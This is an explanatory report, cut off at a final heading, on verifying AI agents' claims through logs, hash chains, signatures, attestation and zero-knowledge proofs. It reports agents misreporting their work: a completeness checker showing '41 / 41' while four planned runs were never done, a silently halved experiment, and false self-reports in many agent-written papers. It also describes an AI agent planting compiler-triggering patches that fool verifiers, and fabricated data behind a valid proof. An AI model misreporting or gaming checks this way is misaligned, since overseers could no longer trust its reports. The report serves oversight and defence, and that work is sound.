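1. It wrote a plan to test four families of a mathematical function at two sizes, 6 and 7.
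2. It wrote a program to launch the runs, but for these four families it included only size 7.
3. Hundreds of steps later, it wrote a checker to confirm that every run had finished. The checker took its list of runs from the launcher.
4. The checker reported "41 / 41" and no missing outputs. The agent repeated this in its closing message and added that no experiments were outstanding.

The four runs at size 6 never took place. The checker worked correctly and would produce the same result if rerun, but it could detect only runs that had started and failed. Comparing the results with the plan would have shown that these four were missing.

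The same model did something similar on an imaging problem. The instructions called for a run with 40 images, but the agent decided the machine had too little memory, used 20, and recorded this decision in its notes. Its final check still printed "missing logs: NONE" because it compared the logs with the experiments described in the agent's own paper. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of these research projects by hand and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work.

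Benchmarks can be circular in the same way. The security company Snyk's scanner scores 100% for every type of flaw in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) because the scanner's findings define the reference list.

The list of what the agent had to cover must therefore come from outside the agent's work. For planned runs, it should come from the customer's instructions. If the agent writes the plan, the customer should approve it and keep a copy before the work starts. For a security review, the company can list every way outsiders can send data to the service and check that the agent tried each one. Nobody can list undiscovered flaws, so the claim "there are no other flaws" stays undetermined however carefully the agent searched.

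## Claims about what the agent did and the records that support them

Sentence (f) of the payment report is "I did not touch customer data." Suppose the agent also claims "I ran the tests once" and "I fixed the analysis plan before seeing the results." The company can rerun the tests to see whether they pass, but a rerun can't show how often the agent ran them last week. False claims by agents about their own conduct are common, and 68 of Lee and colleagues' 135 agent-written papers contained them.

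The evidence therefore has to come from records. The company needs to know who wrote each record, whether the agent could have altered it, and whether it covers everything the agent was able to do.

The claim also has to be precise enough to check. "Customer data" could mean the table called `customers` or any customer's name, which may well also appear in the payments table that the agent had to read. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that somebody must specify four things before looking at the evidence: the rule, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle the claim (including who writes them), and how to get from the records to a verdict. Sentence (f) might be narrowed to a claim the company can check: "From 10 to 14 November, the agent's account read nothing from the `customers` or `cards` tables, according to the database server's access log."

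### Records that the agent's own software writes

A language model can't open a file by itself. A program called a *harness* carries out the commands the model requests and usually writes the log too. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that only the harness wrote the log in each of them.

Such a log can be incomplete even if nobody meant to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one command per turn. When GPT-5.5 sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single command, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with this model, the log lacked commands that the model had sent, yet all 19 logs looked complete.

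Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered logs. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked three language models and a panel of people to spot the changes. The model that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while the people flagged 37% and 10%. Omissions were harder to detect. When the harness had left out a model reply, the same detector called 7 of 14 logs unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 faithful logs.

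### A hash chain with four entries

A log entry can include fingerprints of the files a step used and produced, so that "ran the tests" refers to one version of the code and one output. But anyone who can edit the log can also replace those fingerprints. A *hash chain* makes edits harder to hide by computing each entry's fingerprint from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing one entry changes all the later fingerprints.

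Real systems use a function such as SHA-256 to compute each fingerprint. In a toy version, each entry's text corresponds to a number c, and the new fingerprint is the remainder when 10 × (previous fingerprint) + c is divided by 97.

| Entry | Content | c | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the payments table | 23 | 10 × 0 + 23 = 23 | 23 |
| 2 | Ran the tests: 3 failed | 41 | 10 × 23 + 41 = 271 | 77 |
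| 3 | Ran the tests: all passed | 58 | 10 × 77 + 58 = 828 | 52 |
| 4 | Wrote the report | 16 | 10 × 52 + 16 = 536 | 51 |

This log contradicts the claim "I ran the tests once." Someone could tamper with the log, and the company may or may not have saved the last fingerprint, 51, somewhere else.

| Change | Does the log alone reveal it? | Does the saved 51 reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 to "all passed" | Yes, entry 2 now gives 94 instead of 77 | Yes |
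| Delete entry 2 | Yes, entry 3 now gives 94 instead of 52 | Yes |
| Delete entry 4 | No | Yes, the log ends in 52 |
| Delete entry 2 and recalculate the rest | No, the new chain 23, 94, 83 is consistent | Yes, the log ends in 83 |
| Read the customer table without making an entry | No | No |

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a real system of this kind, which also numbers the entries so that a deletion leaves a gap. Its verifier recalculates the chain and reports the first break. The system provides the latest fingerprint to be stored elsewhere, because only an outside copy can expose a complete rewrite. The company should save a new copy often, since anyone who controls the log can rewrite entries made after the last copy undetected.

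A copy does not help with the last row of the table, where the hash chain is intact because the missing entry was never in it. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a model reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

### Signatures from somebody else

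A signer makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An agent that holds the secret key can sign any log, including a false one, so someone else should hold it. For (f), the obvious signer is the database server. *Notarized Agents* (2026) extends this idea to every service an agent contacts, with each service signing a receipt for what it received. A reader can verify each receipt but can't tell whether any are missing. Sending receipts to several independent logs helps, because a dishonest operator of one log then can't suppress a receipt alone.

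To check the claim "I ran the tests once", the company needs a count of runs. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, present K-Veritas, a tool that keeps this count. The user types `kveritas run` before a command. The tool then fingerprints the code, captures the output and samples the computer's activity every second. It sends one fingerprint of the whole record to a separate service, which signs it with a key the user never receives. The service also registers each run as it ends, including failed and interrupted runs. One published record, from training a small language model, lists one run and no failed or interrupted runs.

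An agent that ran its tests five times under K-Veritas could not pass that off as one run. But it could run them four times without the tool and once with it. To prevent this, the company could keep the tests on its own server, require the agent to submit its code there, and count the attempts.

K-Veritas also runs on the user's machine, where a modified operating system could feed it false readings. It takes results from the program's printed output, so invented numbers can get a valid signature. The tool checks that hardware activity matches the claimed work, which catches crude fakes. Keita and Homan argue that a more convincing fake would take most of the work of real research, but keeping a processor busy is much easier than getting a good result.

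### Public logs and protected hardware

A *transparency log* is a public list that its operator can add to but can't rewrite without leaving evidence. It can hold the outside copy of a chain's last fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026), which uses such a log for agents' sessions, traces the technique from early work on timestamping to Certificate Transparency, the public record of certificates that identify websites.

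These logs usually arrange fingerprints in a tree. With eight entries, the log combines the fingerprints in pairs to make four, then two, then a single *root*. To prove that entry 8 is in the log, the operator supplies three fingerprints: the one for entry 7, the combined one for entries 5 and 6, and the combined one for entries 1 to 4. A reader combines them with the fingerprint of entry 8 and compares the result with the root. For a log with a million entries, 20 fingerprints are enough.

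*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust a company that runs the log for its own agents. A dishonest operator could also show different versions of the log to different readers, who would discover this only by comparing roots.

*Hardware attestation* reduces the need to trust the computer's owner. A chip takes fingerprints of the software the computer loads and signs them with a key that is meant to stay in the hardware. A reader can then check that the computer loaded the expected logging program. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recording programs that keep their signing keys in such hardware.

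The reader has to trust the chip's maker, and the signature doesn't show that the logging program is free of bugs or that its inputs were true. The hardware can also fail, as it did in 2018 when researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel processors. Someone with such a key could produce valid attestations for software that never ran in the protected part of a chip.

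### Actions that leave no entry

Zhao gives a short proof that no checker can confirm a claim like (f) from the agent's own log. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent read only the payments table. In the other, it also read the customer table and left that out of its log. The log is the same in both, so the checker must return the same verdict. "Accepted" would be wrong in the second history and "rejected" would be wrong in the first, so a sound checker has to return "undetermined". Signing or chaining the log doesn't change this verdict, because the log is still identical in both histories.

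Zhao illustrates this with an invented company whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The company's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without recording it, or a person may have used the same account. An account that only the agent could use would make it clearer who sent the fourth email.

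The gateway's list is valuable because the agent didn't write it. Dai and colleagues tested this kind of second record on real agents by recording everything that passed between the harness and the model, then comparing that record with the harness's own log. They counted an item missing from the harness's log as an omission and an item found only there as an invention. On logs from runs with GPT-5.5, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. It did far better than the careful readers, and it doesn't require judging whether a log looks plausible.

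A second record covers only the routes it is set up to log. If the agent can read a backup of the customer table on a shared disk, the database server's log will not show those reads. The company therefore has to list every route to the data and either block it or record it. Keita and Homan add that no action should be able to take effect until its entry exists. Instructing the agent to log its own queries does not meet this condition, but a gateway does if it writes each entry before forwarding the query.

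As with other claims of absence, one reliable counterexample is enough to refute (f), even if half the log is missing.

### Plans written before the results

An agent can show that an analysis plan existed by a certain time by sending the plan's cryptographic hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both.

A timestamp on the plan only partly supports the claim "I fixed the analysis plan before seeing the results." It shows that the plan existed by a certain time, but not that the agent hadn't yet seen the results. If the agent already had the data, it could have run the analysis on Monday and timestamped a matching plan on Tuesday. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) warns that timestamps in a research record don't establish that the plan came before the experiment. The evidence is stronger if someone else controls the data. The company could release the March transactions only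 after receiving the plan's fingerprint, and its database log would show when the agent first read them.

The agent could also timestamp five plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result. A public log that lists every plan under the agent's name would expose this. Each plan should also include the exact query, because a description like "Compare failure rates before and after the release" doesn't specify whether a retried payment counts as a new failure.

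Dai and colleagues' own study shows how a fixed plan can constrain researchers. They used a language model to assess the agent frameworks and registered a target in advance: human annotators had to agree with at least 80% of its verdicts. On a sample that covered every property except the one about outside checks, the annotators agreed with 26 of 33 verdicts (79%), one short of the target, so the researchers drew no conclusions about the sampled properties. Without the registered target, they could have decided afterward that 79% was good enough, and readers wouldn't have known.

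### Signed statements that are false

A signed statement can still be false. SCITT is an internet standard for recording signed statements in transparency logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines the standard and states that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", meaning whoever signed it. Issuers can also choose which statements to register.

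Signatures and logs are still useful because they make a false statement harder to change or disown. Suppose a test service signs "all tests passed" on Monday and the company finds on Friday that three failed. The service can't replace Monday's statement with a more cautious one, and anyone can look up what else it has signed. This matters most if the signer has a reputation or a contract to lose. An agent has neither, so the company that operates it should sign for its conduct.

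A signature is also stronger evidence that a record is true when the signer observed the event and gains nothing by lying. For example, an access log signed by the database server that produced it is good evidence of what the agent's account read. If the server instead signs a summary that the agent sent it, the signature adds almost nothing to the agent's own claim.

### What existing standards record

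Several standards already cover parts of this record-keeping. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes how something was produced, for example that a query *used* the payments table and that the 3.4% *was generated by* the query. According to Dublin Core, an "agent" in PROV is anything that bears responsibility, so the term covers people as well as software. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends the standard to AI agents by adding records of prompts and model responses.

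RO-Crate packages research files with descriptions of them. In-toto and SLSA cover the steps that turn source code into a finished program, and C2PA covers the origin and editing of media.

| Standard | Object | Signer | What a valid record proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV and PROV-AGENT | The history of a result | None required | The history is in the standard format |
| RO-Crate | A package of research files | None required | The package is in the standard format |
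| in-toto | The steps in making a program | Whoever carries out each step | The expected parties signed for the expected steps |
| SLSA | A finished program | Usually the build service | The service stated which source it built the program from |
| C2PA | An image, video or document | The device, software or publisher | The file still matches what the signer described |
| SCITT | Any signed statement | The issuer signs the statement, the log signs a receipt | The issuer made the statement and the log contains it |

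A company could also combine these standards by describing an analysis in PROV, signing the description and registering it through SCITT. The result would show who signed the description and that it hasn't changed, but none of the standards would show that it is complete. According to *NovaFabric*, in-toto and SLSA fit agents poorly because they are designed for a fixed sequence of steps, whereas agents branch and change course.

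Zhao notes that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to keep automatic logs, but the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

### Evidence for an earlier wording

Suppose an engineer approves the sentence "The March release probably contributed to the rise," and the agent then shortens it to "The March release caused the rise." The data and the approval are genuine, but they apply to the weaker sentence. Tiltack and colleagues call it *silent epistemic promotion* when a claim appears better supported or more fully approved than it is because its evidence and approval refer to an earlier version.

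Their remedy, PAC-2026, is a set of rules for publishing a claim. It requires six checks on the exact version that readers will see:

- The evidence belongs to this version.
- The record identifies the required runs and their output files.
- The record states openly whether a measurement took place.
- An authorised person approved this version.
- The published page matches it.
- Later challenges and corrections stay attached to it.

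Each check returns pass, fail or "cannot verify", and a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on another. If all six pass, the publisher gets a single-use permit. If the agent later changes "contributed to" to "caused", the fingerprint changes and the old approval is no longer valid.

Tiltack and colleagues tested the rules on small computer models. The models covered 110,764 safe states, and 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups produced the expected violations. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but nobody has yet tried them with a real publisher or built an independent version. The researchers also have no figures on how often silent promotion happens. The rules don't protect against mistakes by the person who approves a claim.

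*Agentic Publication Protocol* (Lu and Qi, 2026) proposes a simpler method for whole research papers. Researchers publish a folder with the paper, code and data, plus a small file that records the folder's fingerprint, the result of an automatic validation and a person's approval. The file shows which version the person approved, but the approval covers the whole folder and doesn't link individual sentences to their evidence. Lu and Qi don't consider the protocol mature.

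### Keeping failed attempts in the record

A final report can also mislead by leaving out earlier attempts. Luo's XScientist stores an agent's research as a series of checkpoints, like saved versions of code. Failed experiments stay in the history, and a correction adds a new entry instead of replacing the old one. Yin and colleagues have designed but not built a similar log for their claim records, which would also keep human instructions and rejected results. A reader could use it to discover, for example, that a later automatic step had overwritten a person's correction.

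Luo tested XScientist on records from 20 real analyses of a breast cancer dataset. Luo damaged six copies of each record in different ways, such as by changing the code or a result. XScientist's checks rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted all 20 originals. Ordinary version-control software and plain fingerprints did equally well, but they reported only which files had changed, whereas XScientist reported what was wrong with the record.

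All the damage happened after the records were complete, so the test does not cover experiments that the agent never recorded. Luo also acknowledges that someone who controls the whole system could build a false history that passes every check.

According to University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, DREAMS, an agent for materials simulations, can cite only results created by a tool, such as a simulation program. A supervising agent also names in advance the results that the report must include, so that the reporting agent can't quietly omit an inconvenient one. A language model then checks the source of each number. In a test with 62 legitimate cases and 83 deliberate fakes, the most balanced of five models approved 3 fakes and flagged 1 legitimate case. The developers used the same cases to tune the checker's instructions, so it may make more mistakes on new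 ones.

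## Cryptographic proof that a computation was carried out as stated

A reader can recompute a result only with the data and enough computing power. Suppose the payment company's bank wants to know the failure rate since the March release, but the company can't share the transactions because they include customers' names. Or suppose an agent's simulation took a month on a thousand processors. In both cases, someone claims that a program f turned an input x into an output y, and the person checking the claim can't run f on x.

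Cryptographers have two main ways to check that a computation was carried out as stated. In *refereed delegation*, two parties run the program, and a referee settles any disagreement with very little work. With a *succinct proof*, one party shows that y = f(x) by providing a file that is quick to check.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

The party that ran the program is the *prover*, and the one who wants assurance is the *verifier*. Because the bank never sees the table x, the company could pick a table to suit almost any failure rate. To prevent this, the company publishes a hash commitment h, which ties it to one table. Its claim becomes "there is a table x with fingerprint h, and f(x) = y". The prover P uses x to make a proof π, and the verifier V decides whether to accept the claim using only f, h, y and π.

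V should be complete and sound, where soundness here means that if the claim is false, a cheating prover can get V(f, h, y, π) = accepted only with a negligible probability ε. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh (2026), in *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, list a third property, *zero knowledge*, which means that V learns nothing about x except that the claim is true.

The usual test for zero knowledge is whether someone who knew V's random choices in advance could fake an equally convincing exchange without x. If so, the exchange can't contain any information about x. The bank still learns y, which can reveal something about x. For example, if the table held a single payment, the failure rate would show whether that payment failed.

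### Refereed delegation

Suppose two parties run the same program for 2³⁰ steps (about 1.07 billion) and report different answers. Each can produce a fingerprint of the computer's complete state, meaning its memory and registers, after any step. The referee then narrows down the dispute:

1. The parties agree on the state at the start and disagree on the state at the end.
2. The referee asks both for the fingerprint of the state halfway, after step 2²⁹.
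3. If the two fingerprints match, the referee keeps the second half. If they differ, the referee keeps the first half.
4. The referee repeats this on the half that is left.

In a 16-step program where one party goes wrong at step 11, the parties' fingerprints match after step 8, differ after step 12, match after step 10 and differ after step 11. This search takes four rounds because 16 = 2⁴, and a program with 2³⁰ steps would take 30 rounds. The parties now agree on the state after step 10 but disagree on the state after step 11, so the referee carries out step 11. The referee needs only the few memory cells that the step reads. If each state's fingerprint is the root of a hash tree, like those in transparency logs, a party can prove what those cells contained without sending the rest of the memory.

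The referee reaches the right answer as long as one party is honest, even without knowing which one. If both lie in the same way, or nobody runs the program a second time, a false answer goes undetected. *Optimistic rollups*, which process cryptocurrency transactions outside the main blockchain, accept a result unless somebody challenges it within seven days.

The method takes little computation, about two ordinary runs plus the dispute, but the second party needs the input, so it doesn't help the bank. The program must also be deterministic. If two honest parties queried a language model on a shared server, they could get different answers, and the referee would wrongly blame one of them.

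### How a random point exposes a false trace

A succinct proof needs no second party. The prover records the run as an *execution trace*, a table with one row per step, and the rules of the computation become polynomial equations that the rows must satisfy.

Take a program that starts with 1 and doubles it three times. Its true trace is 1, 2, 4, 8. A cheating prover wants to report 10 and submits 1, 2, 5, 10, where only the step from 2 to 5 is wrong. In a trace with a billion steps, a verifier who looked at a few random rows would almost certainly miss one bad step. Polynomials make it much easier to detect:

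1. The prover finds a polynomial T that passes through the trace. For 1, 2, 5, 10 this is T(n) = n² + 1, with n running from 0 to 3. The verifier will check that T(0) = 1 and that T(3) is the reported output.
2. The doubling rule becomes C(n) = T(n + 1) − 2T(n), which has to be 0 at n = 0, 1 and 2.
3. A polynomial that is 0 at those three points is a multiple of Z(n) = n(n − 1)(n − 2). The prover therefore has to supply a factor q such that C(n) = q × Z(n) for every n. Because C has degree 3 at most, q is a single number.
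4. The prover commits to T and q. Only then does the verifier pick a random number r and check that C(r) = q × Z(r).

For the true trace, q = −1/6 works at every r. For the false one, C(n) is −n(n − 2), which equals 1 at n = 1, where it should be 0. The equation −r(r − 2) = q × r(r − 1)(r − 2) then holds only at r = 0, r = 2 and, if q isn't 0, r = 1 − 1/q. If the verifier picks r from a billion numbers, the false trace passes for at most three of them. The prover must fix q before learning r, because a prover who knew that r would be 10 could choose q = −1/9 and pass.

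Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, so a false trace passes with probability at most d/N, where N is the number of values r can take. For a trace with a million rows, d is about a million. If N is about two billion, a false trace could pass up to once in 2,000 attempts, which is too often. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving the output of language models. The system draws these random values from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, and its interactive proof has an error bound of 2⁻¹⁰³.

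The prover commits to many values of T with a tree of fingerprints and reveals only a few of them, rather than sending all of T. A further test confirms that the committed values come from a polynomial of low enough degree. Zero-knowledge systems also mix in random numbers so that the revealed values leak no private information. The prover can derive r from the fingerprint of its own commitments instead of waiting for a verifier to choose it, which lets anyone check the proof later.

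Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh report that for computations with one to 16 million equations, some systems produce proofs of under 200 bytes and others need tens of kilobytes.

### What a proof costs compared with a rerun

Writing equations for each new program is laborious and error-prone. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, avoids this by using one fixed set of equations for a simple simulated processor. Developers write ordinary code, usually in Rust, and compile it for that processor.

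No reliable figure exists for how much slower proving a computation is than running it. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh found no study that tested the systems they survey on a common workload, and the slowdown varies sharply with the kind of work. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication: a full proof takes minutes for test programs of at most 256 instructions, which an ordinary processor would finish almost instantly. Much of that time is probably fixed overhead, so it would be wrong to scale it up for longer programs.

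The figures are better for language models, and proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's Sable proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The hardware and methods differ, but a gap of more than 100,000 times is large enough to show a real improvement despite those differences. Proving is still slow for older models on ordinary processors. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

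Producing Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At public GPU prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents, while a rerun would cost about a seventh of a cent. The proof is 135 megabytes. It isn't zero-knowledge, so Solberg intends it for open-weight models. It covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding isn't consistent enough to prove. That version's most probable next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions, so a company that wants proofs has to serve a slightly different model.

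Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which addresses the worry that a service might secretly substitute a cheaper model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights secret, but by default each proof checks only one token. It can also check every token of a reply, but to a looser standard.

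Readers who can accept a weaker guarantee can use much faster methods. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the model's intermediate values and reveals only those along randomly chosen paths. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, but checking a few random paths can miss a false claim that a full proof would catch.

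### Claims worth proving

A reader who has the data and the program should rerun the program. A proof that takes 50 times as much computation as a rerun saves work overall only if more than 50 readers would otherwise repeat the computation. A proof is the wrong check for most of the payment report. The company owns the transaction table behind (a) and can run the tests in (b). Sentences (c), (e) and (g) don't report the output of a fixed program, and (f) concerns past actions.

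A proof makes more sense when the reader isn't allowed to see the input. The bank's failure-rate query is a good case because the query is short and the table is confidential. Another good case is the agent that used a hosted model to sort 2,000 complaints by topic, because the saved responses don't show which model wrote them. If each complaint and its response came to 200 tokens, proving all 400,000 tokens would cost about $6 at Sable's rate. The proof would show that the named model assigned the labels, but not that the labels are correct.

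### Proving a flaw without revealing it

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) showed that a zero-knowledge proof can show the public that an undisclosed flaw is real, which hash commitments like those on Anthropic's dashboard can't do.

Cheesecloth translates a public program into instructions for a simulated processor that can detect certain errors, such as writing outside allocated memory. The prover supplies the harmful input in secret, and the proof shows that some input leads to a valid run in which the processor detects such an error. The verifier learns the kind of flaw and a limit on the number of steps, but not the input or the faulty line of code.

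Cuéllar and colleagues tested this on old versions of three programs whose flaws were already public:

| Program | Steps in the run | Time to prove | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 1,300,000 | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let outsiders read passwords from a server's memory. The Heartbleed proof covered about ten steps per second, whereas an ordinary processor runs billions. The verifier had to stay online and exchange messages throughout, so the procedure left nothing that a third party could check afterwards.

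Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that Google had found a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies. Google withheld the quantum circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that they exist. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls this the first use of such proofs to disclose a new vulnerability responsibly, though Succinct makes the zkVM that Google used.

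The proof covered a simulator that ran the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the operations. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result, as described in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Mistakes in the simulator let a circuit perform resource-intensive operations uncounted. The forged proof gave a count of zero for the most resource-intensive kind, although the circuit used nearly six million, and Google's verifier accepted it. The cryptography worked correctly, but the program whose output it proved was faulty. Google fixed the simulator, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

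The secret itself didn't last long either. Gidney, one of the researchers behind Google's proof, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that André Schrottenloher in France published circuits needing similar resources about two months later, using ideas from Google's own earlier papers. Gidney now favours open publication, because announcing a hidden solution draws attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. These objections matter less for an ordinary software flaw, where the secret only has to last until the patch. The maintainers need the crashing file itself to fix the flaw, so a proof would mainly serve the public.

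### What a website served

An agent could have made up a saved web page, and recording the encrypted connection doesn't rule this out. The browser and the server encrypt and authenticate messages with the same secret session key, so anyone who has the key can make up a page that looks as if it came from the server.

Tools such as TLSNotary and DECO add another party, often called a notary. The agent and the notary each hold part of the session key, and the agent has to commit to the encrypted traffic before it learns enough of the key to forge a reply. The agent can then reveal one passage, or prove a statement about the page such as "the balance is above $10,000", and keep the rest private.

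The reader has to trust that the agent and the notary didn't work together. The proof also covers only what the server sent to one visitor at one moment, and what it sent may be wrong. A notary is most useful for pages that public archives can't copy, such as a bank statement behind a login.

### Certificates of validity for an agent's actions

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (June 2026), Gabbay proposes applying succinct proofs to actions an agent is about to take. Before issuing a refund, for example, an agent would have to attach a proof that the refund complies with a written policy. This resembles proof-carrying code, except that the proof concerns a single action and the agent's code can stay hidden.

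Gabbay translates logical rules into arithmetic in which 0 means "true" and any positive number means "false". "s equals t" becomes (s − t)². "Both A and B" becomes A + B, which is 0 only if both are, and "A or B" becomes A × B. Suppose a refund r must equal the original payment p and go to account a, the same account b that paid. The policy is then

(r − p)² + (a − b)² = 0.

Refunding $40 to the right account on a $40 payment gives 0. Refunding $45 gives 25, so no valid proof exists.

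The certificate contains the proof and identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the approved settings of the proof system. Longer calculations must include their intermediate steps. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table that contains only 2² = 4 fails the check, even though the statement is true, because it leaves out 2¹ = 2, from which the result should follow.

Gabbay states that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise or that the software translating it into equations is correct. The proposal doesn't yet include measurements of the computing resources it needs. A payment system that can see the refund, the payment and both accounts has little use for a certificate, since it can test the policy itself in a microsecond. A certificate helps when the policy depends on something the receiving system may not see, such as a customer's private spending limit.

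### A perfect proof about invented data

Imagine a proof system with no faults and an error probability of exactly zero. An agent wants to show that the March release raised the failure rate, but it has no data, so it makes up four weeks:

| Share of payments on the new release | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 1.75% |
| 50% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 3.4% |

The agent publishes the table's fingerprint, fits a straight line by regression and proves the result, which is that moving all payments to the new release is associated with a rise of 2.2 percentage points. Every verifier correctly accepts the proof, because a table with that fingerprint exists and the regression on it gives 2.2. The proof does not show that the table matches any actual payments.

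Zero knowledge makes the fraud harder to notice because the verifiers see only a fingerprint of the table. A person who saw the table itself would wonder why four weeks of real payments lay exactly on a straight line.

The remedy is to have someone other than the agent authenticate the input. If the bank signs its settlement file, the agent can prove that the regression gives 2.2 on a table with a valid signature from the bank. The agent would then need the bank's secret key to invent the data. The bank's records could still contain errors, and the agent could pick the most convenient of several signed files.

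The proof also doesn't cover the choice of f, so an agent could run twenty regressions and prove only the one it preferred, or prove the result of the query that double-counts retries.

### Faults in the proof systems

Real proof systems also have faults. Their equations use arithmetic modulo a large prime, while a processor uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, so developers must express each instruction as additions and multiplications. If they leave out an equation, a false trace may satisfy all the others.

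Wen and colleagues give an example from a zkVM called OpenVM, which split certain constants into two parts. It represented 4,095 as 255 + 15 × 256, and the upper part should never exceed 15. The equations didn't enforce this limit, so a prover could use 31 instead, compute with 8,191 and still get a valid proof. Ordinary testing doesn't find such flaws because an honest prover always gets the right answer. Finding them requires tampering with a trace and checking whether the verifier still accepts it.

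Wen and colleagues automated this and in November 2026 reported 14 previously unknown flaws in four of six leading zkVMs. Some allowed forged proofs, while others caused crashes or wrong results that would stop an honest prover from proving a legitimate run. In three unrelated systems, a program could overwrite a register that should always contain zero. The developers have patched all 14. More flaws probably remain, since the tool found only 25 of 37 known flaws.

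In *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026) looked for the same kind of fault by testing whether a given program and input allow exactly one trace. They found 11 previously unknown flaws in five zkVMs. Developers had confirmed six of them and fixed three. The studies have two zkVMs in common, so some of the flaws may be the same.

Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) report in *Proving the Wrong Program* that one such fault cost the payment protocol Payy about $1.9 million in September 2026 through a forged withdrawal. Payy's own equations were correct, but the proof software underneath them had a bug.

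Their own study examines compiler bugs. A zkVM proves that a compiled program ran correctly, so if the compiler translated the source wrongly, the proof covers a program that differs from the source. Of 88 known compiler bugs, 48 could produce a wrong output on the zkVM SP1. Existing programs rarely trigger these bugs by accident. Across 13 programs, the faulty and corrected compilers usually produced identical files, and where the files differed, their outputs matched on every input the researchers tried.

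Deliberate attacks are more worrying. For about $40 per project, an AI agent wrote harmless-looking patches that triggered a known compiler bug in 11 of 20 projects. Most of these patches only made the program fail on a valid input, but four produced wrong outputs. In one of the four, an image editor left a photo unchanged instead of darkening it, and a verifier would have accepted a proof that the unchanged photo was the darkened version. Reviewers can't catch such a patch by reading it, because the source code is correct.

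## Conclusions that need judgement after the numbers check out

Sentence (g) of the payment report is "The March release caused the rise, so you should roll it back." Suppose an employee reruns the query on the company's own table and gets 1.2% and 3.4%. Getting from those two numbers to the advice takes six more steps, and the agent could go wrong at any of them.

| Step | Question about (g) | What the company can recompute | What it still has to judge |
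|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Does a "failed payment" in the table mean a lost sale? | The rate with each retry counted or left out | Which definition fits the problem |
| Analysis choices | Which payments, weeks and adjustments belong in the comparison? | Every combination on a list | Whether the list is complete and each option reasonable |
| Cause | Did the release raise the rate, or did something else change in March? | The size of the effect under a given design | Whether the design's assumptions hold |
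| Generalisation | Would a rollback undo the rise for all customers? | The effect in other weeks and customer groups | Whether next month will be similar |
| Importance | Is a rise of 2.2 percentage points serious? | The cost, at a stated value per lost sale | That value |
| Values | What is the company willing to give up? | The point at which the advice changes | Which losses matter more |

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) separates two parts of causal analysis that benchmarks often grade together. *Identification* means choosing a research design that would reveal the effect if certain assumptions hold, and *estimation* means computing the effect from the data under that design. Rerunning the agent's code checks only the estimation.

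### One table, two opposite answers

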